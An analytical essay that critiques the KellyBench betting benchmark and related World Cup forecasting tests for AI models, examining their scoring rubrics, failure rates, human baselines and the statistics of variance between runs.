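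A bigger problem is that each model's score covers only the matches it chose to bet on. A model bets where its program disagrees with the odds, and if the odds are mostly right, those are the matches where the program is most wrong. In the GPT-5.4 run that switched to penny bets, the program trailed the closing odds by only 0.003 in testing, compared with the model's average of 0.016 on its bets. The two figures come from different samples, but the difference is in the expected direction. Two models with identical programs would also get different scores if one required a larger edge before betting. Scoring every program on all 380 matches would fix this.

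A positive gap also does not rule out a profit. Suppose the odds imply 50% for every outcome, while the true chance is 60% for half of them and 40% for the rest. A program that forecasts 90% and 10% always identifies the more likely side but is far too confident, so its log loss is 0.98, compared with 0.69 for the odds. A bettor who follows it with small flat stakes at odds of 2.0 makes 20p per pound staked on average. A bettor who uses full Kelly with the same forecasts stakes 80% of the bankroll each time and typically loses about a quarter of the bankroll per bet.

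*Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) tries to exploit this by making a program's errors less like the market's. Opus did nearly the opposite when it used the odds as inputs to its programs.

### The sophistication score

Grady and colleagues also graded the strategies themselves. They consulted people who had worked at quantitative betting funds, which bet using statistical models, and wrote a rubric of 45 criteria worth 52 points in total. The sophistication score is the percentage of those points that a strategy earns. To keep the test useful for longer, they published only four of the criteria:

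| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Kelly staking | 1 for full Kelly, 2 for fractional Kelly |
| Team ratings that change over time | 1 for a weighted average or Elo, 2 for a state-space model |
| A special approach for promoted teams | 1 |
| A correction for false positives | 1 |

A state-space model treats a team's strength as a hidden quantity that changes over time, and updates its estimate after each match. A correction for false positives requires stronger evidence as a bettor tests more ideas, because some will look profitable by chance.

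Opus had the highest average score at 26.5%, or about 14 points. GPT-5.4 scored 22.3%, GLM-5 17.3%, Kimi 12.7% and Gemini 8.8%, which is less than 5 points. Scores were low partly because almost every run ignored the data on individual players and used simpler team statistics.

Runs with higher scores tended to have higher returns, a relationship Grady and colleagues call moderate. The relationship between score and ruin looks stronger. About 8% of runs scoring 11 to 18 points ended in ruin, compared with about 55% of those scoring 0 to 5. If these figures cover the 25 main runs, they probably represent 1 of 12 or 13 runs and 5 of 9 runs, respectively.

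The rubric itself creates part of this relationship, because it awards points for fractional Kelly, which is meant to prevent ruin. A high score therefore partly reflects careful staking. Grady and colleagues acknowledge that the staking criteria probably explain the result for ruin. They report a p-value below 0.001, but the runs come from only five models, and Gemini and Kimi account for five of the six ruined runs. Any other difference between those two models and the rest would produce much the same pattern.

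GPT-5.4 is an exception. It never used Kelly staking, so it presumably missed those two points in every run, yet it avoided ruin and had the best average return. Kimi scored higher than Gemini but lost more money. The rubric seems to measure reasonably well how closely a strategy resembles professional practice, but the evidence that it predicts profit is much weaker.

### How common each failure was

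Grady and colleagues also counted how many of the 25 runs had each kind of failure. Most runs had several.

| Failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| No general method for promoted teams | 22 |
| Miscalibrated forecasts for draws or longshots | 22 |
| Betting tools called incorrectly | 13 |
| No Kelly or other principled staking rule in use | 9 |
| Season declared over while still running | 8 |
| Kelly code written but never used | 7 |
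| Forecasting program never retrained | 7 |
| Results leaked into a backtest or forecast | 7 |
| Ruin | 6 |

The two most common failures may help explain why the average return was negative, but they cannot explain much of the difference between runs, because nearly every run had them. Failures that affected a third or half of the runs are more likely to explain that difference. A run could still make money despite a leak, as Opus's did when it gained 21.5%.

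Grady and colleagues compare returns for only one item on the list, retraining. Average losses were 11.1% with full adaptation, 49.6% with partial adaptation and 70.0% with none. The proposed explanation is sensible: a program fitted in August fell behind as the market kept adjusting to new information during the season.

But the models differed in many ways besides how much they adapted. The paper's appendix rates GPT-5.4's adaptation as full, Opus's and GLM-5's as partial, Gemini's as minimal and Kimi's as none. Grouping the models by those ratings, regardless of what each run did, gives average returns of −7.9%, −31.4% and −77.8%. This is much the same pattern, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of retraining from that of being a better model.

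Comparing runs of the same model avoids this problem. Gemini's only profitable run was also the only one in which it retrained, which suggests that retraining helped. But Gemini also kept its stakes small in that run, so the profit may not be due to retraining alone.

The Opus runs are less clear. Two of the five adapted during the season, and the most profitable run was not one of them. One of the two nearly broke even, and the other must have lost 13.8%, 18.8% or 44.7%. The adaptive runs did 7 points better on average than the other three if the loss was 13.8%, 3 points better if it was 18.8%, and 19 points worse if it was 44.7%.

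The causation could also be reversed, because a run that goes broke early has less time to retrain. One form of adaptation was to stop betting seriously, as GPT-5.4 did in its penny-bet run, which protects the bankroll but doesn't improve the forecasts.

### What changed when Opus had more help

Grady and colleagues ran Opus three times under each of three other conditions to test whether the models might have done better with more information or different software.

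In one experiment, Opus had a long research report and more than 30 academic papers on football forecasting and betting. In another, it also had the papers but worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software, instead of the test's usual software. The average final bankroll was lower than normal in both experiments. The second experiment does not show how Opus would have done with Claude Code but without the papers.

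Opus read the report but did not read all the papers thoroughly. Its main change was to use the Dixon–Coles model, a 1997 forecasting method, more often. Grady and colleagues consider that method outdated and suggest Opus has poor "taste" in research. Opus's sophistication score was 29.5% both with and without the papers.

The 29.5% score for runs without the papers is an average of three runs, and the average for all five is 26.5%. If the three are the original runs from early April, the two later ones averaged about 22%. Those two were almost certainly Opus's best and worst, so the pair with its only profitable run would have scored lower on average than the three runs that all lost money.

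In the third condition, Opus could read the rubric itself. Its sophistication score rose to 55.0%, though it still did not follow every instruction. Its average return was −0.7%, about 10 percentage points better than usual.

The improvement in returns is encouraging, but three runs are too few to confirm it, because returns in Opus's ordinary runs varied by 66 points. It is also unclear whether Opus forecast better or just bet less. Two of the published criteria, fractional Kelly and the correction for false positives, lead to smaller or fewer bets, and a bettor who hardly bets will have a return close to 0%. The number and size of the bets in these runs would help distinguish between the two explanations.

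### Two people and a method from 1997

Grady and colleagues also recruited two people and gave each a week to build a forecasting program. One, the "human quant", had two years of football forecasting experience. The other was an AI researcher with five years of experience in deep learning but none in sports betting.

KellyBench also tested the Dixon–Coles model. It gives each team an attacking and a defensive strength, estimates how many goals each side should score, and converts those estimates into probabilities for each result. The model gives recent matches more weight than older ones.

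The table shows the five best results, counting each AI model once by its average.

| Strategy | Return | Bets |
|---|---|---|
| Human quant | +5.1% | 39 |
| AI researcher | −4.3% | 140 |
| GPT-5.4, five runs | −7.9% | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, five runs | −11.2% | 202 |
| Dixon–Coles | −15.4% | 249 |

The paper states that the Dixon–Coles model and the human strategies "outperformed all models evaluated". This is wrong about Dixon–Coles, which beat GLM-5, Gemini and Kimi but lost to GPT-5.4 and Opus. Elsewhere the paper correctly states that Dixon–Coles beat three of the five models. The claim that it beat all five was also false for the April averages, in which Opus lost 11% and GPT-5.4 lost 13.6%. Between seven and nine of the 25 runs did better than Dixon–Coles, depending on the unknown returns of three GPT-5.4 runs.

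Both people beat every model's average. The AI researcher's lead over GPT-5.4 was small, and their Sharpe ratios were almost the same, at −0.33 and −0.35.

The human quant's profit is only modest evidence that the quant had an edge and that the season was beatable. It came from 39 bets, and the quant's own program estimated a 38% chance of losing money on them, assuming its probabilities were right. A bettor with no edge who placed 39 equal bets at odds of 3.0 would still make a profit more than a third of the time. Three of the AI runs also made much more than 5.1%.

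The quant's method is better evidence of skill. The strategy scored 73.1% for sophistication, nearly three times Opus's average. The quant designed about 260 inputs for the program and kept fewer than ten, after several that had worked for a few seasons failed in the final backtest. If all 260 were useless, about 13 would still pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance, more than the quant kept. Grady and colleagues report the same problem in an AI model's work, where every input the model added because it helped on one set of matches failed on later ones.

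The quant called the task hard and the bookmaker's margin "very unforgiving", and said the public data probably left only small edges. With more time, the quant would have built more inputs from the data on individual players.

### Whether anyone could beat these odds

The main objection to KellyBench is that the odds may be unbeatable with the data provided. The Premier League is one of the most closely studied betting markets. The models lack tracking data, the coming match's line-ups and detailed data on set pieces such as corners and free kicks, all of which the closing odds can reflect. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* notes that closing odds are harder to beat than opening odds because traders have already corrected them.

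If the odds are unbeatable, the best strategy is to bet as little as the rules allow, and returns mostly measure how little each model bet. A bettor who stakes one penny on each of the 120 matchdays can lose at most £1.20 of the £220, or about 0.5%. That would have beaten every model's average and the AI researcher.

Grady and colleagues give two replies. The first is that the models used their data poorly, so KellyBench can still measure progress even if a profit is impossible. This seems right, but it is a better defence of the log loss and sophistication scores than of the returns.

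Their second reply is that a bettor does not need all the information, because a program can combine its own forecasts with the odds, which already reflect the missing facts. They cite Bill Benter, who did this when betting on horse races in Hong Kong. However, combining the two only helps if the program's forecasts contain information that the odds do not reflect. Benter's success shows that this was possible in Hong Kong racing, but not whether it is possible with public data on the Premier League.

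*Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (2017) reports sustained profits from football betting, in both simulations and real betting. The strategy was to treat the combined odds of many bookmakers as the true probabilities and bet when a price was too generous by that measure. That would be difficult in KellyBench, which shows the model only one bookmaker's price for each bet.

A profit in one season would not prove much. Winkelmann, Ötting and colleagues (2024), in *Are Betting Markets Inefficient?*, simulated betting markets and found that even a fully efficient one can look beatable for a period. The human quant's 5.1% could easily come from such a period.

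Grady and colleagues also defend their choice of odds with a 5.3% overround by pointing out that the models typically lost more than 10%. This argument is weak for the two best models, because a bettor pays the margin on every pound staked, and a season's stakes can add up to several times the bankroll. Opus placed 202 bets in an average run, many of them between £2 and £5. It lost 11.2%, while a bettor with no edge would expect to lose 9% to 23% of the bankroll to the margin if all 202 bets were in that range. GPT-5.4 mostly staked 4% to 8% of its bankroll at a time. It lost 7.9%, while 115 such bets would cost a bettor with no edge 21% to 37% on average.

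The bookmaker's margin alone could account for everything GPT-5.4 and Opus lost, even though their forecasts were worse than the market's. If the odds are accurate apart from the margin, every bet loses about 5% on average, however bad the forecast. In that case, bad forecasts increase losses by making bets look profitable when they aren't, which leads the bettor to stake more money and bet more often.

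## What the spread between runs can show

The bookmaker's margin may explain why GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost money on average, but it was the same in every run, and GPT-5.4's best and worst runs still finished 67 points apart. Luck alone could produce a gap that wide, and five runs per model are too few to separate luck from skill at the top of the table.

### Strategy, luck and a shared season

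Runs of the same model differ partly because the model settles on a different strategy each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's profitable run used two gradient-boosting programs and retrained them every day. Another Gemini run trained a random forest on only five columns of bookmakers' odds. It won a £100 bet early on, stopped changing its strategy on the second matchday and lost 63.6%. Accidents also make runs differ. One Kimi K2.5 run was about 16% ahead when a garbled command put £251, or 98% of the bankroll, on Burnley against Luton.

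Luck in the choice of bets adds to this. Two runs with nearly identical programs will bet on different teams if one requires a slightly larger edge, and the results of a few such bets can decide the season. Timing can also decide it. Grady and colleagues describe a GLM-5 run that reached £464 by winning bets on longshots, then kept betting on underdogs over the last fifteen matchdays and finished with £155.

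Every run also shares the luck of the season itself, such as the unusually high scoring in 2023–24. If goals follow a Poisson distribution, that scoring raised the chance of three or more goals in a match from about 50% to 64%. A program trained on earlier seasons would therefore tend to overestimate the value of bets on "under 2.5 goals", whichever model wrote it. Draws were also rarer, so backing every draw at prices that normally return 95p per pound would have returned about 80p, although bookmakers may have adjusted their prices during the season.

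More runs average out differences in strategy and in the choice of bets, but not the effect of the particular season, because every run uses the same match results, including Burnley's loss to Manchester City. Some tests avoid this problem by changing the market between runs. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) used 30 random seeds in a synthetic market and gives a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 30% for the average return from simply buying and holding. That strategy involves no choices, so its return can vary only if the market does. In KellyBench, a fixed strategy such as the Dixon–Coles program would lose 15.4% in every run.

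Nobody has measured how much of a KellyBench return comes from the season. The returns of GPT-5.4 and Opus both have a standard deviation of about 25 points from run to run. If the season contributes as much variance as everything else combined, it adds another 25 points of uncertainty about how either model would do in other years, and rerunning the same season would not reduce it.

### What luck does to a bettor with no edge

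A hypothetical bettor knows exactly as much as the bookmaker and places 115 independent £1 bets at odds of 3.0, where 115 is the average number of bets GPT-5.4 placed in a season. With a 5.3% overround, each bet has a 31.7% chance of winning and loses 5p on average, with a standard deviation of £1.40. Over 115 bets, the expected loss is 115 times as large, but the standard deviation is only 10.7 times as large because it grows with the square root of the number of bets.

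| Fixed stake, as a share of the starting bankroll | Average return | Standard deviation | Average for the best of five bettors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −6% | 15 points | +12% |
| 4% | −23% | 60 points | +47% |

About a third of these bettors make a profit at either stake. The 4% row is calculated as if a bankroll could fall below zero. In practice, about one in six of those bettors would run out of money before the last bet.

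The last column is a useful comparison for the benchmark's best runs. GPT-5.4's 34.1% gain and Opus's 21.5% gain are both within the range expected from the luckiest of five bettors with no skill. These gains illustrate why *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against selecting the best run after seeing the results.

Luck can also account for the whole spread among the top two models' runs, so the winning runs need not have had better strategies than the losing ones. Opus's 202 bets, at £2 to £5 each, would give a bettor with no edge a standard deviation of 18 to 45 points, and Opus's was 24. GPT-5.4 mostly staked 4% to 8% of its bankroll, which would produce a larger spread by luck alone than the 25 to 28 points its five runs show (a range because three of the returns are known only as a total). The comparison is rough, because one GPT-5.4 run mostly bet pennies and different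 runs probably backed some of the same teams.

Bad luck is not the only explanation for the ruined runs. Kimi's 98% bet was an error, and one ruined Gemini run staked a flat £10 on every bet. If that run placed 360 bets, Gemini's average, the bookmaker's margin alone would have cost it about £181 of its £220. That strategy was likely to end in ruin even without bad luck.

Results on most tests of AI agents vary much less from run to run than those on KellyBench, where GLM-5's five returns have a standard deviation of about 33 points. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran GLM-5.1 five times and found a standard deviation of 0.94 points on a 100-point scale. Half of its 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others, but those changes largely cancelled out in the average. In KellyBench, all the bets draw on one bankroll, so a large loss in September reduces what the model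 can stake in April.

Trading tests are a closer comparison. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), two runs of the same model finished 5.2 points apart on average, and the best and worst models were 8.7 points apart. On KellyBench, two runs of the same model finished about 35 points apart on average, and the best and worst models were 82 points apart. Relative to the variation between runs, KellyBench separates the best and worst models somewhat better than the trading test did. It separates GPT-5.4 from Opus much less clearly, since their averages differ by 3.3 points.

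### Opus's average after three runs and after five

A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the average a model would reach over endless reruns of the season. For a small number of runs, the usual formula is:

average ± t × SD / √n

Here SD is the standard deviation of the returns and n is the number of runs. The multiplier t comes from the t-distribution, because a few runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. For a 95% interval, t is 4.30 with three runs and 2.78 with five.

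| Claude Opus 4.6 | First three runs | All five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | −11.0% | −11.2% |
| Standard deviation | 9.6 points | 24.4 points |
| t / √n | 2.48 | 1.24 |
| 95% interval | −35% to +13% | −41% to +19% |

Two more runs halved the multiplier on the standard deviation, but the interval still widened because the standard deviation grew by a factor of 2.5. The first three runs happened to finish close together, which made Opus look steadier than it was. Three runs are too few to estimate the spread precisely. Their sample standard deviation was 9.6 points, but the true one could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 60.

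The same caution applies to *EvolveTrade* (2026), which ran each of its trading experiments three times and reported the average and standard deviation. Three runs are better than one, but they give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation.

If the first three runs carried over unchanged from early April, the two runs added for Opus were its best and worst, and so were the two added for GPT-5.4. Each result would happen by chance one time in ten, and both together about one time in a hundred. The software or settings may have changed between the two batches, in which case combining them would be a mistake. But Grady and colleagues mention no such change, and a coincidence noticed afterwards is weak evidence of one.

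The formula assumes that runs are independent and come from the same distribution, and that their returns are roughly normally distributed. The last assumption is reasonable for Opus but clearly fails for Gemini, whose interval includes impossible losses of more than 100%.

| Model | Average return | 95% interval from five runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | about −39% to +23%, or slightly wider |
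| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | −41% to +19% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −92% to −11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | −138% to +6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −102% to −77% |

Only GLM-5 and Kimi have intervals entirely below zero. For GPT-5.4 and Opus, five runs do not rule out a positive long-run average, even in this one season.

### What ruin does to an average

The averages above are arithmetic. Averaging KellyBench's logarithmic reward and converting the result back to a percentage gives the geometric average, which is about −14% for Opus. A bettor who carried £220 through all five Opus runs in turn would end with about £103, whereas losing the arithmetic average of 11.2% each time would leave £121.

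The choice of average matters much more when some runs end in bankruptcy. A single bankrupt run makes a model's geometric average −100%, so GLM-5, Gemini and Kimi tie for last. In the arithmetic average, Gemini's 33.7% gain offsets about a third of the 100% loss from one bankruptcy. The geometric average is closer to what matters to a bettor with one bankroll, but it discards most of the information about three of the five models.

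Reporting the number of ruined runs alongside the arithmetic average avoids some of this, but those counts are small too. Opus and GPT-5.4 had no ruined runs, yet a model with a 40% chance of ruin would get through five runs safely about 8% of the time. Even the contrast between Gemini's three ruins and Opus's none has a p-value of 0.17 in Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the models were really the same.)

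### Testing matchdays and testing whole runs

To compare the models, Grady and colleagues pooled the logarithmic returns from every matchday in each model's five runs, up to 600 returns per model. They used the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks two models' returns together and checks whether one model's tend to be higher. Five models make ten pairs, and running ten tests makes it more likely that at least one result will look significant by chance. They corrected for this with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by ten, the next by nine and so on.

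Five of the ten pairs of models differ significantly at the 5% level. Opus differs significantly from Gemini (p < 0.001) but not from GPT-5.4 (p = 0.209).

Grady and colleagues warn that these tests may overstate significance, because all the runs share one match schedule and the effective sample is smaller than it looks. The more similar the runs are, the smaller the effective sample. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) cites a finding that ten agents built on the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters, because they made similar errors. If KellyBench runs overlapped to the same degree, five of them would be equivalent to about 1.3 independent runs, and their 600 matchdays to about 160 independent ones.

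Matchdays within a run are not independent either. One bad forecasting program can lose money from August to May, and the pooled test counts each of those losses as separate evidence against the model.

The test also ignores the size of each gain or loss, apart from its rank. A model that wins a little on most matchdays and loses heavily on a few can therefore rank well and still lose money. This may be why Opus differs significantly from GLM-5 (p = 0.010) while GPT-5.4 falls just short of a significant difference (p = 0.057), even though GPT-5.4 has a better average return than Opus.

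Using each run's final return as a single data point avoids the dependence between matchdays, but it leaves only three data points per model. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even if every run of one model beats every run of the other, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. This test therefore could not have shown a significant difference between two models in the April results.

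With five runs per model, there are 252 ways to split the ten runs into two groups of five, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. Correcting for ten comparisons raises it to 0.08, above the 5% significance level. The table compares the paper's p-values with those calculated by comparing whole runs, using the reconstructed returns. A range means that the result depends on GPT-5.4's three unknown returns.

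| Pair | Pooled matchdays, corrected | Whole runs, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Opus and GPT-5.4 | 0.209 | 0.7 to 1 |
| Opus and GLM-5 | 0.010 | 0.06 |
| Opus and Gemini | below 0.001 | 0.14 |
| Opus and Kimi | below 0.001 | 0.008 |
| GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 | 0.057 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 and Gemini | below 0.001 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 and Kimi | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| GLM-5 and Gemini | 0.121 | 0.33 |
| GLM-5 and Kimi | 0.121 | 0.10 |
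| Gemini and Kimi | 0.736 | 1 |

The comparison between Opus and Gemini changes the most. Opus's runs beat Gemini's in 20 of the 25 possible pairings, but Gemini's one good run beat all five of Opus's, which is enough to make the result inconclusive.

A rank test on ten numbers has little power, so it can miss real differences between the models. It also treats a loss of 45% against one of 78% the same as a loss of 45% against one of 46%. A t-test also uses the sizes of the gaps. It gives a p-value of about 0.001 for Kimi against either of the top two models, which remains significant after the correction, though the test assumes normally distributed returns. Kimi was almost certainly worse than GPT-5.4 and Opus on this season. The evidence about GLM-5 and Gemini is weaker, and there is essentially none for ranking GPT-5.4 above Opus.

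With a sixth run per model, the rank test's lowest possible p-value would be 0.002, or 0.02 after correction, so the difference between two models would count as significant if every run of one beat every run of the other. The five extra runs would cost at most about $10,000 if none cost more than a GPT-5.4 run.

### Reshuffling Opus's matchdays

Grady and colleagues also used a hierarchical bootstrap to estimate how often Opus would make money. They simulated 50,000 seasons, each time picking one of the five Opus runs at random and filling every matchday with a return drawn at random from that run. About 33% of the simulated seasons were profitable.

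Resampling a run's matchdays with replacement is a reasonable way to show how much its result depends on a few good days. Each matchday is missing from about 37% of the seasons simulated from its run and appears at least twice in 26%, so a run whose profit came from one big win will often lose money in the simulations.

But the 33% comes mostly from two runs. A fifth of the time, the simulation picks the run that gained 21.5%, so that run contributes at most 20 percentage points. The run that lost 0.3% probably contributes about 10, since roughly half of its reshuffled seasons should end in profit. With another five runs, the figure could easily be quite different.

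Reshuffling also scatters losing streaks and removes any gradual decline as a program goes out of date. It applies the same percentage returns at any bankroll, although many of Opus's stakes were at a fixed minimum of £2 to £5, which became a larger share of the bankroll as it shrank. Every simulated season contains only days from 2023–24.

Opus's 33% is about what a bettor with no edge would achieve by guessing. Such a bettor would make a profit about 30% of the time after placing 202 bets at odds of 3.0, and about 34% of the time after placing 115. The result therefore gives little support to the paper's suggestion that Opus has "some potential" to make money.

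### How many runs would be enough

The number of runs needed to tell two models apart depends on the ratio of the noise to the gap. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level, the standard approximation is:

runs of each model = 15.7 × (SD / gap)²

Confirming the observed 3.3-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus would take about 900 runs of each, assuming a standard deviation of 25 points. At $2,000 a run, the 1,800 runs would cost about $3.6 million if Opus costs as much as GPT-5.4. Larger gaps would take far fewer runs to confirm. The gap between Opus and GLM-5 would take about nine runs of each, and the gap between Opus and Gemini about eleven, before any correction for multiple comparisons. For two models as variable as GPT-5.4 and Opus, five runs each are enough to reliably detect only gaps of about 50 points or more.

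Other agent tests need far fewer runs than KellyBench. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) calculated how many runs are needed to compare methods for improving AI agents on four benchmarks. Detecting a gap of 3.4 points, the median in nine earlier papers, would take 5 to 23 runs per method. Detecting the same gap in KellyBench would take about 850.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. Scores for identical set-ups varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature (which controls randomness in the model's output) to zero did not remove the variation. The runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text. Repeated runs are now recommended, but most papers still report only one run of each task, so a reported improvement of two or three points may be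 noise.

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each task several times and calculating beforehand how many runs are needed to detect the expected gap. According to the summary of their analysis in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36. Five runs would be a respectable number for a coding test, but they are too few for KellyBench because a season of betting is much noisier.

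Bjarnason and colleagues also suggest reporting how often at least one of several attempts succeeds and how often all of them do. If success means making a profit, GPT-5.4, Opus and Gemini are tied, with one success in five runs each. Two runs picked at random from any one of these models' five would include a profitable one 40% of the time and would never both be profitable. These figures describe the best case fairly but leave out Gemini's three ruined runs.

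Adding more runs of the same season would be a poor use of money, because even 900 runs of each model would only show which one does better on the 2023–24 season. Spreading the runs over several seasons would be more useful. Suppose again that the season and the run each contribute a standard deviation of 25 points. Five runs of one season estimate a model's general ability with a standard error of about 27 points, while one run in each of five seasons reduces that to about 16 for the same price. Running both models on the same seasons would also allow paired comparisons, in which the luck they share partly cancels out. Grady and colleagues acknowledge that stronger conclusions would need more seasons and describe the single season as a first step.

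Replaying programs the models have already written may be even cheaper. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) found that a model trading directly could have a Sharpe ratio anywhere from −1 to +2 on identical market data. It therefore has models write a trading strategy as code, which always gives the same result on the same data, so any variation between runs comes from the code. In three of the five Opus runs, the model kept the same program all season. General Reasoning could refit those programs to earlier data and replay them over other seasons for little more than the cost of computing time. Replaying runs in which the model changed its approach midway would still require the model.

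Researchers can also learn more from the runs they already have. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* treats a year's return as a single draw but also examines each of the 9,101 purchases and sales behind its results. Half of them beat the market over the next five days, as expected by chance. The paper also ranks each run against versions in which random choices replace the agent's. Of 91 runs, seven ranked above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th, when chance would put four or five at each end. A similar test for KellyBench would replace each bet with a random one at similar odds and the same stake. It could show whether GPT-5.4's 34.1% gain was unusual for those stakes and odds, without another $2,000 run.

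## Whether other betting tests rank the models the same way

Two research groups had AI models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 men's football World Cup before kick-off. One test awarded points for correct answers, and the other counted money won and lost on bets. Claude Opus 4.8 picked the right result in 69 matches in both tests, but it came first in one and last in the other.

Models could not benefit from remembering results in either test, because the matches had not yet been played. But each group ran its test only once, so neither measured how much a model's result varies from run to run.

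### A $100 limit on every match

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok through their ordinary chat interfaces. About 24 hours before each match, each model searched the web, gave probabilities for the three possible results, and either staked up to $100 of imaginary money on one of them or declined to bet.

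The models had no season-long bankroll, so an early loss could not shrink later stakes. The overround averaged about 5%, close to KellyBench's 5.3%. However, most of the odds were opening odds, which are usually easier to beat than the closing odds KellyBench uses.

The betting market was the fifth competitor. It placed no bets, but its odds, with the margin removed, served as forecasts.

| | Correct results | Log loss | Bets | Total staked | Profit | Profit as a share of stakes |
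|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 71 | 0.803 | 104 | $6,305 | +$650 | +10.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 0.814 | 55 | $1,471 | +$118 | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68 | 0.820 | 103 | $8,660 | +$322 | +3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69 | 0.806 | 73 | $1,519 | −$275 | −18.1% |
| Betting market | 71 | 0.807 | | | | |
| $100 on every favourite | 71 | | 104 | $10,400 | +$1,041 | +10.0% |

The simplest strategy, betting $100 on every favourite, made more money than any of the models. It would normally lose about $500 to the bookmaker's margin, but favourites won more often than their odds implied. Grok backed the favourite in all but five matches, so its profit is weak evidence of skill.

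The percentages in the last column are not comparable with KellyBench returns, which are relative to the starting bankroll. As a share of the $10,400 that each model could have staked, the results range from a 2.6% loss to a 6.3% gain. The gap is 9 points, compared with 82 points between the best and worst averages on KellyBench.

Gemini 3.1 Pro took both tests. On KellyBench, it lost 66% on average and went broke in three of five runs. It was hardly more cautious in the World Cup test, where it staked an average of $84 out of a possible $100, but the limit kept it from losing much on any one match.

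Gemini's forecasts were also much closer to the market's. Its log loss was 0.013 worse than the market's, compared with 0.068 on its KellyBench bets. Part of the difference comes from scoring all 104 matches instead of only the ones it bet on. Web access probably helped too. Gemini mentioned the odds in only 12% of its forecasts, but its probabilities followed the market's closely.

### How a good forecaster lost money

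Claude was the only one of the four models to lose money, but its forecasts were among the best. It had the lowest Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities, where lower is better) and the second-lowest log loss. Ding and colleagues stress that no model beat the market's Brier score. Grok and Claude had slightly better log loss than the market, but the margins were too small to mean much.

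Matching the market is enough for a good forecasting score, but not enough to overcome the bookmaker's margin. Grok's log loss was only 0.004 lower than the market's. At a 5% overround, a bettor who backs all three results needs it to be about 0.05 lower. Grady and colleagues say they test betting rather than forecasting alone because even a forecaster who is more accurate than the public can go broke by misjudging the edge on some bets.

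In the individual bets that Ding and colleagues published in the dataset *wc2026 agents*, Claude made a more basic mistake by placing a bet that its own forecast implied would lose money on average. It gave Turkey a 43% chance of beating Australia, then staked $25 on Turkey at odds of 1.7, which require a 59% chance to break even. Its expected loss was about $6.70, and it lost the full $25 when Australia won 2–0.

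By Claude's own probabilities, nine of its first thirteen bets had an expected loss at the odds used to settle them. Claude looked up odds itself and may have found better ones for some matches, but at the odds it cited for Turkey, the bet still needed about a 57% chance of winning to break even.

Ding and colleagues blame Claude's loss mainly on betting against the market. Of its 73 bets, 58% were against the favourite, and those bets lost 24% of the money staked on them. But Claude had already lost $154, more than half of its final loss, before it first bet against a favourite. Its thirteen bets on the first sixteen matches were all on favourites, and eight of those matches ended in draws.

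Claude then switched at a bad time. From the seventeenth match on, about 42 of its 60 bets were against the favourite. Betting $100 on every favourite would have lost about $560 over the first sixteen matches and made about $1,600 over the other 88. Each model bet on all its matches in one long conversation, so the early draws may have influenced the switch. After losing $15 on a draw between Austria and Jordan, Claude wrote that it had relied too much on the idea that opening matches are cautious.

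Luck could also explain the whole loss. A bettor with no edge who placed 73 equal bets at odds of 3.0 would do at least as badly as Claude about one time in five.

Grok is an exception to the claim that every model lost money betting against the market, since it made 33% on such bets. It placed only five of them, so the profit is not evidence of skill. Ding and colleagues also call Grok's staking "Kelly-like" because its stakes rose with its confidence, with a correlation of 0.85. The label fits poorly, because the correlation between Grok's stakes and the edge it claimed was just 0.13.

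*LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* describes a series of hackathons where people's AI agents staked money on financial forecasting programs, and some of these agents also misused good forecasts. In one New York round, five agents inverted their programs' predictions because that had worked on practice data. All five lost between 10% and 34%, while the six agents that left the predictions alone gained between 12% and 22%. The five made the same mistake as agents that trusted a flawed backtest on KellyBench. All eleven faced the same market, though, so their results are closer to one observation than to eleven.

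### The same matches, scored in points

*WORLDCUP ARENA* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the same World Cup matches. For each match, the models received a file of background information on both teams and could search the web. They then answered seven questions, including the result, the exact score and whether there would be more than 2.5 goals. Each question was worth between 1 and 4 points, for a maximum of 16 per match. The exact score was worth only 2 points, although the models got it right least often. The models placed no bets, so the test did not measure how well they chose stakes.

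Claude Opus 4.8 came first with 897 points, including points for predictions about the tournament as a whole. ByteDance's Seed had 853, GPT-5.5 845, Kimi K2.6 839, Gemini 3.1 Pro 827 and GLM-5.2 813.

Without Seed, which KellyBench did not test, the order is somewhat similar to KellyBench's. In both tests, GPT and Claude take the top two places and Gemini comes fourth, while GLM and Kimi swap third and last place. Two random orders of five models would agree at least this well about 22% of the time. All the models except Gemini were newer versions than those KellyBench tested, so the comparison is mostly between developers.

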